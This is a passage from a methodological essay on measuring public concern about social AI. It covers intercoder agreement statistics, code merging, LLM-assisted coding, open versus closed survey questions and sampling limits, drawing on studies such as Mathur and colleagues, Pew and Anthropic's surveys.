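| 1 | 28 | 1 | 97% | 0.097 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 29 | 0 | 100% | 0.066 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 97% | 0.033 | 0.00 |

The coders agree more often in the second row than in the first, but alpha is lower. With so few yeses, coders would rarely disagree even by chance, so a single disagreement lowers alpha a lot.

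The last two rows differ by one coding decision. In both, the first coder marks the concern in one answer out of 30. If the second coder marks that answer too, alpha is 1, and if she doesn't, alpha is 0. If neither coder ever uses the code, expected disagreement is zero and alpha can't be calculated.

### Rare codes behind a high score

In Mathur and colleagues' survey, 4% of participants worried about reduced human ability. A code that rare should appear about once in 30 answers, and there is more than a one-in-four chance that it won't appear at all. Even the codes for manipulation and accountability, which each cover 10% of participants, would each appear only about three times. An alpha of 0.89 for the whole codebook is therefore very weak evidence that the authors could agree on any of these three codes.

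Menzner and Leidner show that rare codes contribute little to one common kind of overall score, which counts every yes-or-no decision about every code equally. Apart from a small correction for sample size, this score is an average of the scores for each code, weighted by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of judgements that are yes. A code that applies to half the answers therefore gets the most weight, and a very rare code gets almost none.

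Mathur and colleagues don't say how they combined the scores for their codes. If they weighted each code by how often it was used, their published percentages suggest that "No concerns", presumably the easiest code to apply, would carry roughly 19% of the weight in the overall score, and the three rarest codes together would carry roughly 7%. The coders could then have agreed no better than chance on those three codes and still reached 0.89 overall, provided they averaged 0.96 on the rest.

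This happens in real data too. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X by people protesting the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Two coders applied ten codes to every post. They agreed 94.9% of the time on average, but the average alpha was only about 0.51. One coder used the code for over-reliance on AI in making decisions once and the other never used it, so they agreed on 99.9% of posts, but alpha was 0.

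The coders disagreed more seriously about the code for AI taking over the roles of human partners, which is close to the worry about weaker human connection. They agreed on 93.6% of posts, but one applied the code to 1.8% of posts and the other to 7.7%. If only one of them had coded the posts, the reported share would have differed about fourfold depending on which one it was.

Lai prefers a different measure, AC1, arguing that alpha is unfairly low for rare codes. AC1 averaged 0.93. For a yes-or-no code, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that coders gave the code. This is almost zero when a code is rare, so nearly all the coders' agreement counts as better than chance. In the first two rows of the table above, AC1 would be 0.91 and 0.96, which ranks them in the opposite order from alpha.

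*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes the argument behind this choice as it applies to kappa scores, which correct for chance in much the same way as alpha. The statistician Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, objects that kappa scores estimate chance agreement from all the coders' decisions, as if the coders had made every one at random. Other statisticians reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when nearly all the cases are alike.

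The reply is more convincing for counting concerns. Lai's over-reliance code has an AC1 score that rounds to 1.00, although the coders never both applied it to the same post. That score is fair for confirming that almost nobody mentioned over-reliance, but it doesn't show that the coders could recognise over-reliance when someone did.

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main measure before they see the results, and to report the figures for each code separately. They also warn that irrelevant codes can inflate raw agreement. In their example, people who disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck will still agree that it contains no other animals. Adding a dozen more animals to the list would raise their measured agreement, even though they would still disagree about whether the drawing shows a rabbit or a duck.

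### Should researchers measure agreement at all?

Some researchers reject agreement scores for a more basic reason. In reflexive thematic analysis, developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the researcher interprets what people say and builds themes from it, instead of sorting answers into categories that any trained person could apply. Glessmer (2026) quotes Braun and Clarke as treating subjectivity "as a resource for research" and rejecting "the notion that coding can ever be accurate". If no coding is correct, agreement between two coders may only show that they have learned to read in the same way.

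This approach can bring out connections that are lost when concerns are coded separately. For example, a reflexive analyst could base a main finding on the claim that people who let a machine handle their own stress also get worse at caring for others, even if only one participant said so.

Braun and Clarke (2020), in *One size fits all*, also object that editors and reviewers promote agreement scores as a requirement for all thematic analysis, including kinds that don't share their assumptions. *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a study of people who label data for AI, follows Braun and Clarke's approach. Two researchers each coded all the data, then met to compare their interpretations and discuss how their backgrounds had affected them. They didn't calculate an agreement score, because they saw reaching consensus as interpretation "rather than a metric of objectivity".

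The case for scores is more practical. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that measuring agreement can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. Researchers can also use a low score to spot a vague definition while they still have time to rewrite it. Without a score, readers can't easily tell that a published 8% might have been 2% with a different coder.

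Some researchers compromise by reporting how well coders agreed without treating the score as a strict test. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study about sexual and reproductive health, two researchers merged their separate lists of codes and recoded every interview with the merged list. They reported a kappa of 0.70 and published the list.

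Whether a study needs an agreement score depends on what it claims. A researcher who reports that 16.5% of people raised a concern implies that someone else using the same definitions would get a similar number, and an agreement score tests that. Shekhar and Mabaso made no such claim about the YouTube comments they read, so a score would have added little. Researchers who develop themes through personal interpretation and then report percentages for them should give readers some evidence that others could reproduce the counts.

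Agreement still doesn't prove that the coding is right. Two authors who wrote the definitions together could share a misreading of what participants meant.

### Splitting and merging codes

If Mathur and colleagues had merged data privacy and data misuse into one code, it would have covered between 33 and 56 people, depending on how many mentioned both.

The merged code would still tie with reduced human connection for first place if it covered 33 people, and it would be far ahead if it covered 56 (28% of participants). If the two worries were unrelated among the 127 people who had any concern, about six people would have mentioned both, and the merged code would cover 50. People who worry about being recorded are probably more likely to think of hackers too, so the true figure may be lower than 50.

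But someone who merges these codes could just as reasonably merge reduced human connection with overreliance. Based on the totals alone, that merged code could cover from 33 to 61 people, and privacy might lose its lead again. The paper sorts its codes into broader groups, such as "privacy/data" and "social/psychological", but it doesn't report how many people mentioned at least one concern in each group, which would settle the question.

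Pew Research Center made the opposite choice and put the erosion of human abilities and connections under one heading, which ranked first at 27%. If Pew had split the heading and the answers had divided evenly, each concern would have had 13.5% and ranked below accurate information (18%) and control (17%). To rank first, one of the two would need more than two-thirds of the combined answers. Judging by the examples Pew gives, abilities might well have that many.

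Anthropic coded cognitive atrophy (16.3%) separately from wellbeing and dependency (11.2%). If almost nobody raised both, a merged category would reach nearly 27.5% and replace unreliability (26.7%) as the most common concern. So in all three studies, grouping the same answers differently could change the top concern.

Splitting a code makes most sense when the worries it covers have different remedies. Better security protects people from hackers, but it doesn't stop a company from collecting too much. However, narrower codes appear less often, which makes agreement between coders harder to test, and each split adds a boundary that coders can disagree about. Someone who writes "I don't want strangers getting hold of my chats" could mean hackers or employees.

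Even so, it is usually safer to start with narrow codes, because researchers can combine them later. With the coded answers, they can merge privacy and misuse and count each person once. To separate abilities from connections in Pew's combined code, they would have to go back to what people wrote.

### Testing definitions on hard cases

Even a definition that seems clear can be hard to apply to an awkward answer. Mathur and colleagues print seven answers with the codes assigned to them, and at least two of those codes are hard to reconcile with the published definitions.

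One answer, about "bad actors" using AI to spread false information, is coded as both data misuse and manipulation. Data misuse is defined as people hacking or exploiting data that the AI has collected, but the writer doesn't mention collected data. Manipulation fits better, although its definition describes social AI manipulating its users, while this writer fears people who would manipulate the AI first. The code for incorrect responses arguably fits too, since it covers AI that may "mislead users", but it isn't applied to this answer.

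Whoever coded this answer probably chose data misuse as the nearest match, because Mathur and colleagues' list has no category for malicious use, as Anthropic's does, or for crime and other bad purposes, as Pew's does. If other participants wrote similar things, some of the 23 people counted under data misuse may not have been worried about data.

In the other hard case, two people had much the same fear. One wrote that AI systems "can misread situations", with bad results in healthcare, which is presumably why that answer has the code "incorrect responses". The other didn't trust AI with "health and stress detection" or believe it could read emotions accurately. That answer has the two codes for overestimating AI's abilities, one social and one functional.

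The definitions of those codes refer to users who overestimate what the AI can do. This writer didn't say that anyone would, and was personally doing the reverse. A clearer rule might read:

> The code "overestimated social ability" applies only if the writer fears that people will trust the AI's understanding too much. If the writer only doubts that the AI understands people, the code is "incorrect responses".

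The difference affects how to interpret the code for overestimated social ability, which sixteen people received and which has no counterpart in the studies of AI in general. If many of them only doubted that the technology works, this is mostly a familiar complaint about accuracy. If they feared that lonely or ill people would trust a machine too much, the worry is specific to social AI, and a warning label might help more than better software.

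The published definitions are only a line long, so the full coding rules may cover some of these cases. Researchers can find such problems early by collecting answers that nearly fit two codes, writing down which code applies and why, and asking someone who didn't help write the codebook to code them.

### How well do language models code answers?

Language models can code far more text than people could read. Two people could code 200 short answers by hand, but not Anthropic's 80,508 interviews. The evidence on how accurately models do this is mixed.

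*AIn't Nothing But a Survey* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two other models on German survey answers about why people take part in surveys. Even with a ready-made coding scheme, the models' results "could paint a very different picture" from human coding. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 study by Mellon and colleagues, which used British people's answers about the most important problem facing the country. When given full descriptions of more than 50 categories, language models coded those answers much better than older kinds of software did.

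The topic, its complexity and perhaps the language may explain the difference. Newer models such as the one Mathur and colleagues used probably do better than those tested in 2025. But if accuracy varies this much between topics, high accuracy on political problems is weak evidence of high accuracy on loneliness, so each study needs its own test.

Comparing codes from several models can help researchers find doubtful cases. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models separately coded 756 student answers and chose exactly the same codes for 445 of them (58.9%). This standard is strict, since a single extra code from one model counts as disagreement. The researchers accepted the 445 directly and used a further step to settle differences in the rest. They note that agreement between models shows the coding's reliability, "not its validity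 against human judgment". Models that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes.

Anthropic has compared Claude's labels with people's in a study of conversations. The labels matched 93.9% of the time for identifying requests to create content, 89.8% for identifying pushback, and 84.3% for classifying the type of emotional conversation. The lowest figure was for the emotional category, the closest to social AI, which is a little worrying. But these percentages aren't corrected for chance, and labeling a long conversation is a different task from labeling a two-sentence survey answer.

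Small errors can badly distort the counts of rare concerns. Suppose a model finds every genuine case but also wrongly adds each code to 2% of the other answers. In a survey of 200 people, a concern that 33 people raised would be counted about 36 times, while one that 4 people raised would be counted about 8 times. The final check by Mathur and colleagues may have caught such errors, but reviewers can easily accept a plausible code that is already there. A harder test would have someone code a fresh sample, with extra examples of the rare codes, without seeing the codes the model chose.

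Other researchers object to using these models for any interpretive work. In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (2025), Jowsey, Braun and colleagues present the views of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries, who argue that reflexive analysis requires a human who can reflect on their own position. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice.

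In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) reply that a complete rejection could stop methods from developing and isolate qualitative researchers from other fields. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares many of the signatories' worries but doesn't think they justify refusing all uses. She proposes distinguishing AI-led from human-led analysis.

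By that distinction, Mathur and colleagues' study is mostly led by people, because two authors chose the categories and the model applied them. The argument about reflection is weaker here, since anyone who follows the definitions is supposed to reach the same result. The environmental objection applies no matter who writes the codes.

### What a study should publish

Readers can check a count only if they can see how the researchers produced it. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026), whose authors used a model to help with their own coding, cites guidelines for reporting such work. These ask for the model's role, its exact version and settings, the prompts, and thorough human checking. For a study of public concerns, a fuller list would be:

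- **The question and the answers:** the exact wording, and the anonymised answers if participants agreed to share them.
- **The codebook:** each definition, with an example that fits, one that nearly fits, and a rule for telling them apart.
- **The test:** how many answers the researchers used to write and test the codes, and how they chose them.
- **Agreement for each code:** how often both coders said yes, both said no, or differed.
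- **The model:** its version, settings and full prompt.
- **Corrections:** how many of the model's codes people changed, and which ones.
- **The coded data:** which codes each answer received, so that others can merge them.
- **Empty answers:** how the researchers treated blanks and replies such as "N/A".

Mathur and colleagues name the model they used, define each code in one line and include some coded answers. They don't report agreement for each code, the prompt, or how many codes they changed in the final check. Anthropic published example prompts for its later analysis of the same interviews about jobs. The exact model version matters because companies change and withdraw models. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey* warns that researchers may then be unable to repeat the coding in a later survey.

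Lai published a detailed codebook and the agreement figures for each code, which reveal a problem in the counts. The paper's rule is to count a post only if both coders applied the code. Lai reports 143 posts for "personal relevance", the code for AI making people feel valued and understood. But the second coder applied it to only about 64 posts, and the agreement figures imply that both coders applied it to about 40. The published total matches the first coder's figure, as do the totals for at least six other codes. The coders may have settled their differences afterwards, almost always in the first coder's favour. If they didn't, the share of posts with this code is 2.7% under the paper's rule, not the reported 9.6%.

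## Why do open questions and checklists give such different figures?

Mathur and colleagues asked people to describe their concerns about social AI, and about one in six mentioned weaker human connection. When pollsters asked Americans directly whether AI would damage relationships, half or more said it would.

Differences in the studies' samples and subjects explain some of the gap, but a similar gap appears within a single survey. Kennedy and colleagues asked Pew's respondents both kinds of question in June 2025. About 15% of all adults, answering in their own words, gave the loss of human abilities and connections as their main reason for rating AI's risks high. When choosing from a set of answers, 50% said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The open-ended figure was less than a third of the other, even though its category also included lost abilities.

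### Thinking of a worry and agreeing with one

People answering an open question are counted as having a concern only if they think of it, find it worth mentioning and bother to write it down. In a closed question, they only have to read the concern and agree with it. Someone who worries about lonely teenagers may write only about hackers because a hacker emptied her bank account last month.

Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, describe open questions as a way to measure attention. Without a list of options to steer them towards a topic, people answer with what is already on their minds. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested experimentally whether these answers reflect the concerns that matter to people, and concluded that on balance they do.

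What people leave out is harder to interpret. Open questions take more effort than closed ones, and people skip them more often, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Mathur and colleagues required participants to write something, but participants could name a single worry and move on.

Researchers can get longer answers by pushing for them. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a health survey in which interviewers asked people to promise careful answers, gave them instructions and told them how well they were doing. People then listed about a fifth more items in answer to open questions. A similar increase would raise Mathur and colleagues' 16.5% to about 20%, still far below 50%.

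Some scholars have suspected that open questions mainly measure how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found little sign of this in American political surveys. Almost everyone answered the open questions, and the few who didn't seemed to lack interest in the particular question rather than the ability to answer open questions.

People also can't write about a harm they have never heard of. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans using 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems in how companies build the systems, including how they collect data. Someone who doesn't know that a companion app trains its AI on users' chats won't mention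 this in an open answer, but might well tick it on a list. Open questions therefore probably understate concern about practices that users can't see.

Closed questions have the opposite weakness, because people will give opinions on things they have hardly considered. In experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, 30% of people gave a view on proposed laws that few, if any, of them could have known about. When the question offered a "no opinion" option, the share fell to 10% or less.

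Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read. In another experiment, 59.6% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are. A comparable group saw the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame, and 43.2% disagreed with it. Without a tendency to agree, the two percentages should have been about the same.

Pew's question about relationships let people answer that AI would make no difference or that they weren't sure, so the 50% figure is unlikely to come mostly from people guessing or simply agreeing. But it measures what people expect, and some may expect AI to harm relationships without worrying much about it.

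### What people want from a job

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the best-known experiments on open and closed questions in 1979. They gave comparable groups of people different versions of the same question, so any large difference in the answers had to come from the version. In one experiment, they asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, and the other chose from a card with five options. The table gives the results as Kalton and Schuman report them.

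| Answer | Chose it from the card | Gave it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (coded as "stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
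| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Good working conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

The card nearly tripled the figure for accomplishment and raised the one for advancement almost tenfold, but it made little difference to pay or job security. So there is no fixed rate for converting an open figure into a closed one. If a worry comes up in 10% of open answers, 12% of people might tick it on a list, or 60% might.

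Nearly 60% of the open answers did not fit any of the five options on the card, yet almost everyone who saw the card chose one of those options. Some people who would have written that they wanted to like their job probably chose "a feeling of accomplishment" as the closest option. A list can remind people of things they had forgotten, but it can also group different answers under one heading. Similarly, a teacher who worries that children no longer write their own essays might tick "cognitive dependency".

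Schuman and Presser then tried a fairer list, based on what people had written. It still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two versions still gave different percentages for the options they shared.

They found an even larger gap when they asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list, 61.5% chose it, but without a list only 4.6% gave a similar answer. It seems unlikely that most people who didn't mention independent thinking thought it was unimportant. They may have considered it too obvious to mention, or taken the question to be about something more practical, like schooling.

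Open questions aren't necessarily more accurate. Schuman and Presser, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, warned that the phrasing of an open question can also "constrain responses in unintended ways". Mathur and colleagues asked about "risks or harms", so a person who simply finds it sad to have a robot for a friend might have thought that didn't count. Kalton and Schuman also report indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one.

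*Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, a later national experiment, looked at why people seem to know more about politics when they can choose from a list. The number and difficulty of the options mattered more than whether the question was open or closed. Questions about concerns have no right answers, so they may not follow the same pattern. But the result suggests that two checklists can give different figures from each other, as well as from an open question.

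### How Anthropic arrived at 64%

The largest checklist of AI fears is in the Public Record, a survey Anthropic commissioned from YouGov. It surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. YouGov recruited a separate sample from its panel in each of the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most places and 500 in six, and got between 232 (Alaska) and 1,902 (New York). Anthropic reports results weighted to match the population on state, age, gender, education and race.

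Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged each one that personally concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted the top four points, from "somewhat worried" upwards, as worried. By this measure, 64% of respondents worried about losing jobs to AI, 56% about cognitive dependency and 52% about misinformation. Each of the other 17 harms, including criminal use, surveillance, terrorism and AI "going rogue", worried fewer than half.

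This scoring counts mild and severe worry equally. Suppose that 50% of people were somewhat worried about one harm and 6% were at the top of the scale, while for another harm 6% were somewhat worried and 50% were at the top. Both would score 56%, although the second would be a far more serious public concern. The headline figures therefore show how many people are at least somewhat worried about each harm, but not how worried they are.

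The checklist also makes it easy to report many worries. Each of the 20 harms on the list worried at least a quarter of Americans. Together with the three highest figures, this implies that the average person worried about at least six or so of them. That is several times the 1.2 concerns that Mathur and colleagues' participants typed on average, though the two groups answered different questions.

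The format can also change which worry ranks first. Job loss ranked first in the Public Record but far behind the loss of abilities and connections in Pew's open answers, partly because Pew asked for one main reason. Job loss seems to be a worry that most people share but few put first, and such a worry can top a checklist but hardly appear in answers to an open question.

Being on the list may have raised the figure for cognitive dependency for the same reason it raised the figure for "to think for themselves" in Schuman and Presser's experiment. Few people would say they are happy for AI to leave people unable to think for themselves, so many will express some worry when a checklist mentions the possibility. The 56% figure is therefore good evidence that Americans value independent thinking, but weaker evidence that they often worry about losing it.

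Anthropic measured hopes differently, by asking people to choose their top three from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, with 48%. People could express as many fears as they liked but only three hopes, so we can't conclude from these figures that more Americans fear for jobs than hope for cures. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

Comparing groups who answered the same checklist is usually safer. If a list raises everyone's worry by a similar amount, the difference between two groups stays about the same. The Public Record found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. A stricter definition of worry would lower both figures, but daily users would probably still be less worried than non-users.

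Kalton and Schuman warn against relying on this too heavily, though. In the experiment on jobs, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when people chose from the card, but not when they answered in their own words.

### Percentages of whom?

Even two open questions can seem to disagree if researchers calculate their percentages from different groups. Pew's 27% is a share of only the people who rated AI's risks high, while Mathur and colleagues' 16.5% is a share of everyone in their survey. Someone who compared them directly might conclude that people think about human connection more when asked about AI in general than when asked about social AI.

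The difference disappears when both studies use the same kind of base.

| Share of | Mathur and colleagues: weaker human connection | Kennedy and colleagues: loss of abilities and connections |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 16.5% (33 of 200) | About 15% (27% of 57%) |
| People with a worry | 26% (33 of 127) | 27% of those who rated the risks high |

The close match is partly a coincidence. Pew's category is mostly about abilities, and Pew didn't put the question to the 26% of adults who rated the risks medium. If it had, and they had given this reason just as often, the figure for all adults would have been about 22%.

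A third possible base is the total number of concerns people mentioned. Mathur and colleagues assigned 231 codes for concerns to their participants' answers, and weaker human connection accounts for 14% of them. This figure would fall if people wrote longer answers with more worries, even if the same number of people mentioned human connection.

The Public Record's percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who skipped the question or didn't know, so they show how widespread a worry is. A share of only the worried people shows what their worries are about, but it can rise just because people with milder worries have dropped out of the group.

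### What participants had just read

People answer a question with the earlier part of the survey fresh in their minds. Before Mathur and colleagues asked about concerns, participants had read a definition of social intelligence and rated three statements about each of the 12 imaginary situations.

In every situation, an AI monitors or notices a person's condition. None of the situations is about friendship or romance, although these are among the main uses of companion apps. Participants were also told to assume that the AI "can store and process interaction data".

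The survey's descriptions probably increased some concerns and reduced others. People who have just imagined a machine monitoring a patient's emotions, and read that it can store data, have more reason to think of privacy than of a teenager in love with a chatbot. The participant who was scared of human-controlled robots in homes was almost certainly reacting to the survey, which had just described a person in Canada operating a robot in Mexico.

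Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions came before the answers, so the answers are not "entirely unprompted". The 16.5% is still much closer to a spontaneous figure than the poll results are, because nothing in the definitions or situations suggested that social AI might weaken human connection.

Earlier questions can substantially affect people's answers to later ones. Kalton and Schuman describe an American crime survey in which a random half of the adults first answered questions about neighbourhood safety and the police. That half then reported about 20% more personal crimes against them and about 13% more property crimes than the other half. Some people may have reported more crimes because they were trying to be helpful, but researchers who studied the data concluded that the earlier questions had mostly improved the reporting. Similarly, a scenario about hospital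 monitoring might help people express a privacy concern they already had.

Earlier questions can also make people leave things out. In a British experiment, 34% said driving standards in general had fallen, but only 27% said so when they had just answered a question about younger drivers. Some may have assumed that the general question was about other drivers. Mathur and colleagues' participants could likewise have left out their objections to emotion monitoring because they had already given the hospital scenario a low rating.

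The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain for any particular concern. Researchers could measure the effect by asking a random half of participants about their concerns before showing them any scenarios. Haaland and colleagues recommend open questions for such tests, because a list of answers would itself change what people think about.

### Which format suits which question

Open questions are best for finding out what people think of unprompted, and closed questions for finding out how many share a worry once they have considered it. Pollsters usually use an open question to ask about the most important problem facing the country, according to *Question Wording*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research. A researcher who wants both figures should ask the open question first, because reading a list beforehand would influence people's answers to it.

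| What the researcher wants to know | What to ask | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which concerns people think of | An open question before any list or scenario | The share of everyone asked |
| How many people share a concern | A closed question with a "not sure" option | Each level of worry separately |
| Which concern matters most | A choice from a list based on open answers | The ranking, not how many are worried |
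| Why people hold a view | A closed question, then an open "why?" | The reasons, and who got the question |
| Whether a concern is growing | The same question in the same questionnaire | The change between surveys |

In *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* (2012), Schuman criticises both people who treat a poll percentage as a literal picture of public opinion and people who think polls are worthless because clever wording can produce any result. When he directed a survey centre in Michigan, a medical research society asked him to measure support for using animals from pounds in experiments. He agreed only if an opponent helped to write the questions. The two sides settled all but two of their disagreements over wording. For those two, he tried both versions on random parts of the sample. The wording made little difference in one case but clearly changed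 the result in the other. Companion companies and their critics could test their questions about social AI in the same way.

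## Whose concerns do these studies represent?

Researchers hear only from the people who answer their questions, however well the questions are worded. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report that 39% said chatbots do more to hurt and 19% said more to help. Pew recruits people at random, so these are good estimates of what American adults think. The participants who told Mathur and colleagues about weaker human connection had all signed up to take paid surveys, and nobody knows exactly how they differ from adults who haven't.

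### Where participants come from

For a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a population, which lets them calculate how far off the results might be by chance. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. Some researchers instead study a single company's customers, read what people post online, or interview volunteers.

| Source of participants | Example | Who is missing | What it can support |
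|---|---|---|---|
| Probability panel | Pew's surveys | People who turn down the invitation or don't speak the survey's languages | The share of all adults who hold a view, with a margin of error |
| Opt-in panel | Mathur and colleagues, using Prolific | People who don't take online surveys | Comparisons between questions or groups, and rough national figures if the researchers weight the results |
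| One company's users | Anthropic's interviews | People who avoid AI, have given it up or ignored the invitation | What interested users of that product hope for and fear |
| Forum members | Henriksen and colleagues' Replika posts | Users who never post | How people describe their experiences and argue about them |
| Interview volunteers | Manoli and colleagues' heavy users | People too busy or too private to talk to a researcher | Why people hold a view, and how a harm might come about |

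Researchers can correct some of these gaps by weighting the results to match the population, as in the Public Record survey. Whatever makes some people more willing than others to join a survey panel is much harder to correct for. Probability panels have a milder version of the same problem, because people can refuse to join them too.

### How far can 200 people stand for the public?

Mathur and colleagues accepted adults who lived in the United States and were fluent in English, and paid them $12 an hour. The participants were 18 to 78 years old, with an average age of 41. They had a wide range of jobs, and 53% were men.

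Their experience of AI may have been less typical. Half used a chatbot every day and another 29% used one a few times a week. In Elon University's May 2026 poll, 65% of American adults used one weekly.

A sample with too many heavy AI users will also have too many people with firsthand experience of AI companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, although only 8% did so weekly. Heavy users were 11 times more likely than others to have used it this way.

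Suppose for a moment that the 200 had been a random sample. Chance alone would still make the percentages uncertain. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who raised a concern and n is the number of people. For weaker human connection, p is 0.165 and n is 200, so the margin is 5.1 percentage points and the interval is 11.4% to 21.6%. Wilson's method, which works better for small percentages, gives about 12% to 22%. For a concern that 10% of people raised, such as manipulation, it gives about 7% to 15%. Only four people were uneasy about physical robots, so the interval for that concern is about 1% to 5%.

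These are 95% intervals. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

Prolific's members aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger, by an amount the formula can't measure. Mathur and colleagues say they do not use the sample "to estimate population-level public opinion", so a headline such as "one in six Americans fears that AI will weaken human connection" would go beyond their findings.

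### Why a larger sample wouldn't fix this

Suppose a quarter of the country uses a chatbot daily, and 10% of those daily users would mention weaker human connection, compared with 20% of everyone else. The national figure would be 17.5%, but a survey in which half the participants are daily users would tend to find 15%.

With 200 participants, the interval around that 15% would run from about 11% to 21%, so it would include the true figure. Surveying 20,000 people from the same pool would narrow the interval to between 14.5% and 15.5% without correcting the estimate, so it would exclude the true figure.

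In this example, the researchers could fix the error by giving less weight to daily users, because the survey asked about chatbot use and the national figure was available. But weighting doesn't work for a trait that nobody measured. People who hate the idea of strangers storing their opinions probably aren't on Prolific, and if there are many of them, the survey will understate concern about privacy.

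Readers can also overlook who is missing from a large sample. Of Anthropic's 80,508 interviewees, 11.2% worried about wellbeing and dependency, with a margin of error of only 0.2 points by the formula above. But every interviewee had a Claude account and chose to talk to Claude about AI. Someone who had closed their account because they were talking to Claude too much couldn't have taken part.

### What small interview studies can establish

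Even one clear case in a study of 17 people may be enough to show that a worry exists and explain how it arises, although a study that small can't show how common the worry is. For example, the woman in Ma and colleagues' study who sent her AI partner a photo shows that a user may act on a chatbot's promise about privacy.

Small samples are also quite good at finding common concerns. If 10% of a group hold a concern and would mention it in an interview, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 randomly chosen members will raise it. For a concern that 1% hold, the chance is only 26%. So if nobody in a small study mentions a fear, it is probably not very common in the group the researchers drew from, but some people in that group may well have it.

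Interview volunteers aren't randomly chosen either, and the variety of people interviewed again matters more than the number. Manoli and colleagues talked to heavy users, and Zhang and Li to young women in China with AI partners. Ten interviews with people who had quit, or with the husbands and parents of heavy users, would probably reveal concerns that neither study could find, while another hundred with similar participants might add little.

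### Differences by age and ethnicity

Pew's June survey found large differences among respondents that the average doesn't show. The table gives the answers about loneliness. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or said that chatbots neither help nor hurt.

| Group | More hurt | More help | Not sure | "Hurt" among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39% | 19% | 27% | 67% |
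| Ages 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| Ages 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| Ages 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| Ages 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |
| White | 43% | 16% | 28% | 73% |
| Hispanic | 35% | 23% | 26% | 60% |
| Black | 30% | 21% | 34% | 59% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 25% | 37% | 22% | 40% |

Adults under 30 stood out mainly because so few of them were unsure whether chatbots help or hurt lonely people. Nearly half said chatbots hurt, more than in any other age group, but they were also among the most likely to say chatbots help. Among people who chose a side, those aged 65 and over were the most likely to say chatbots hurt.

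Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. For companionship, the figures are 7% and 1%.

This also helps explain why a YouGov survey seems to contradict Pew's. YouGov asked nearly 10,000 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong about AI romance. According to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), almost half of young adults thought it would improve human happiness through emotional support over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over. Young adults were more hopeful than older people in both surveys, but only Pew's question also let people say that chatbots do more harm than good, and more young adults chose that answer. The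 surveys also covered different countries, and Pew didn't ask about romance.

Asian Americans were the only ethnic group in Pew's survey who leaned positive, on loneliness and also on stress (34% help, 21% hurt). They were more divided on depression (30% help, 26% hurt). Kikuchi and colleagues note that Asian adults tend to be more optimistic about AI in general, and that ethnic differences in views of AI remain after accounting for education and income. Asian Americans' answers may therefore not reflect much about their views on companionship in particular. Pew's estimates also leave out Asian adults who don't speak English, many of whom are presumably recent immigrants with different views.

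Opinions also varied with what chatbots were used for. Among all adults, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, and 17% said they do more to help. For stress, the split was closer, at 29% to 22%. Gender, education and income made little or no difference.

### Differences between countries

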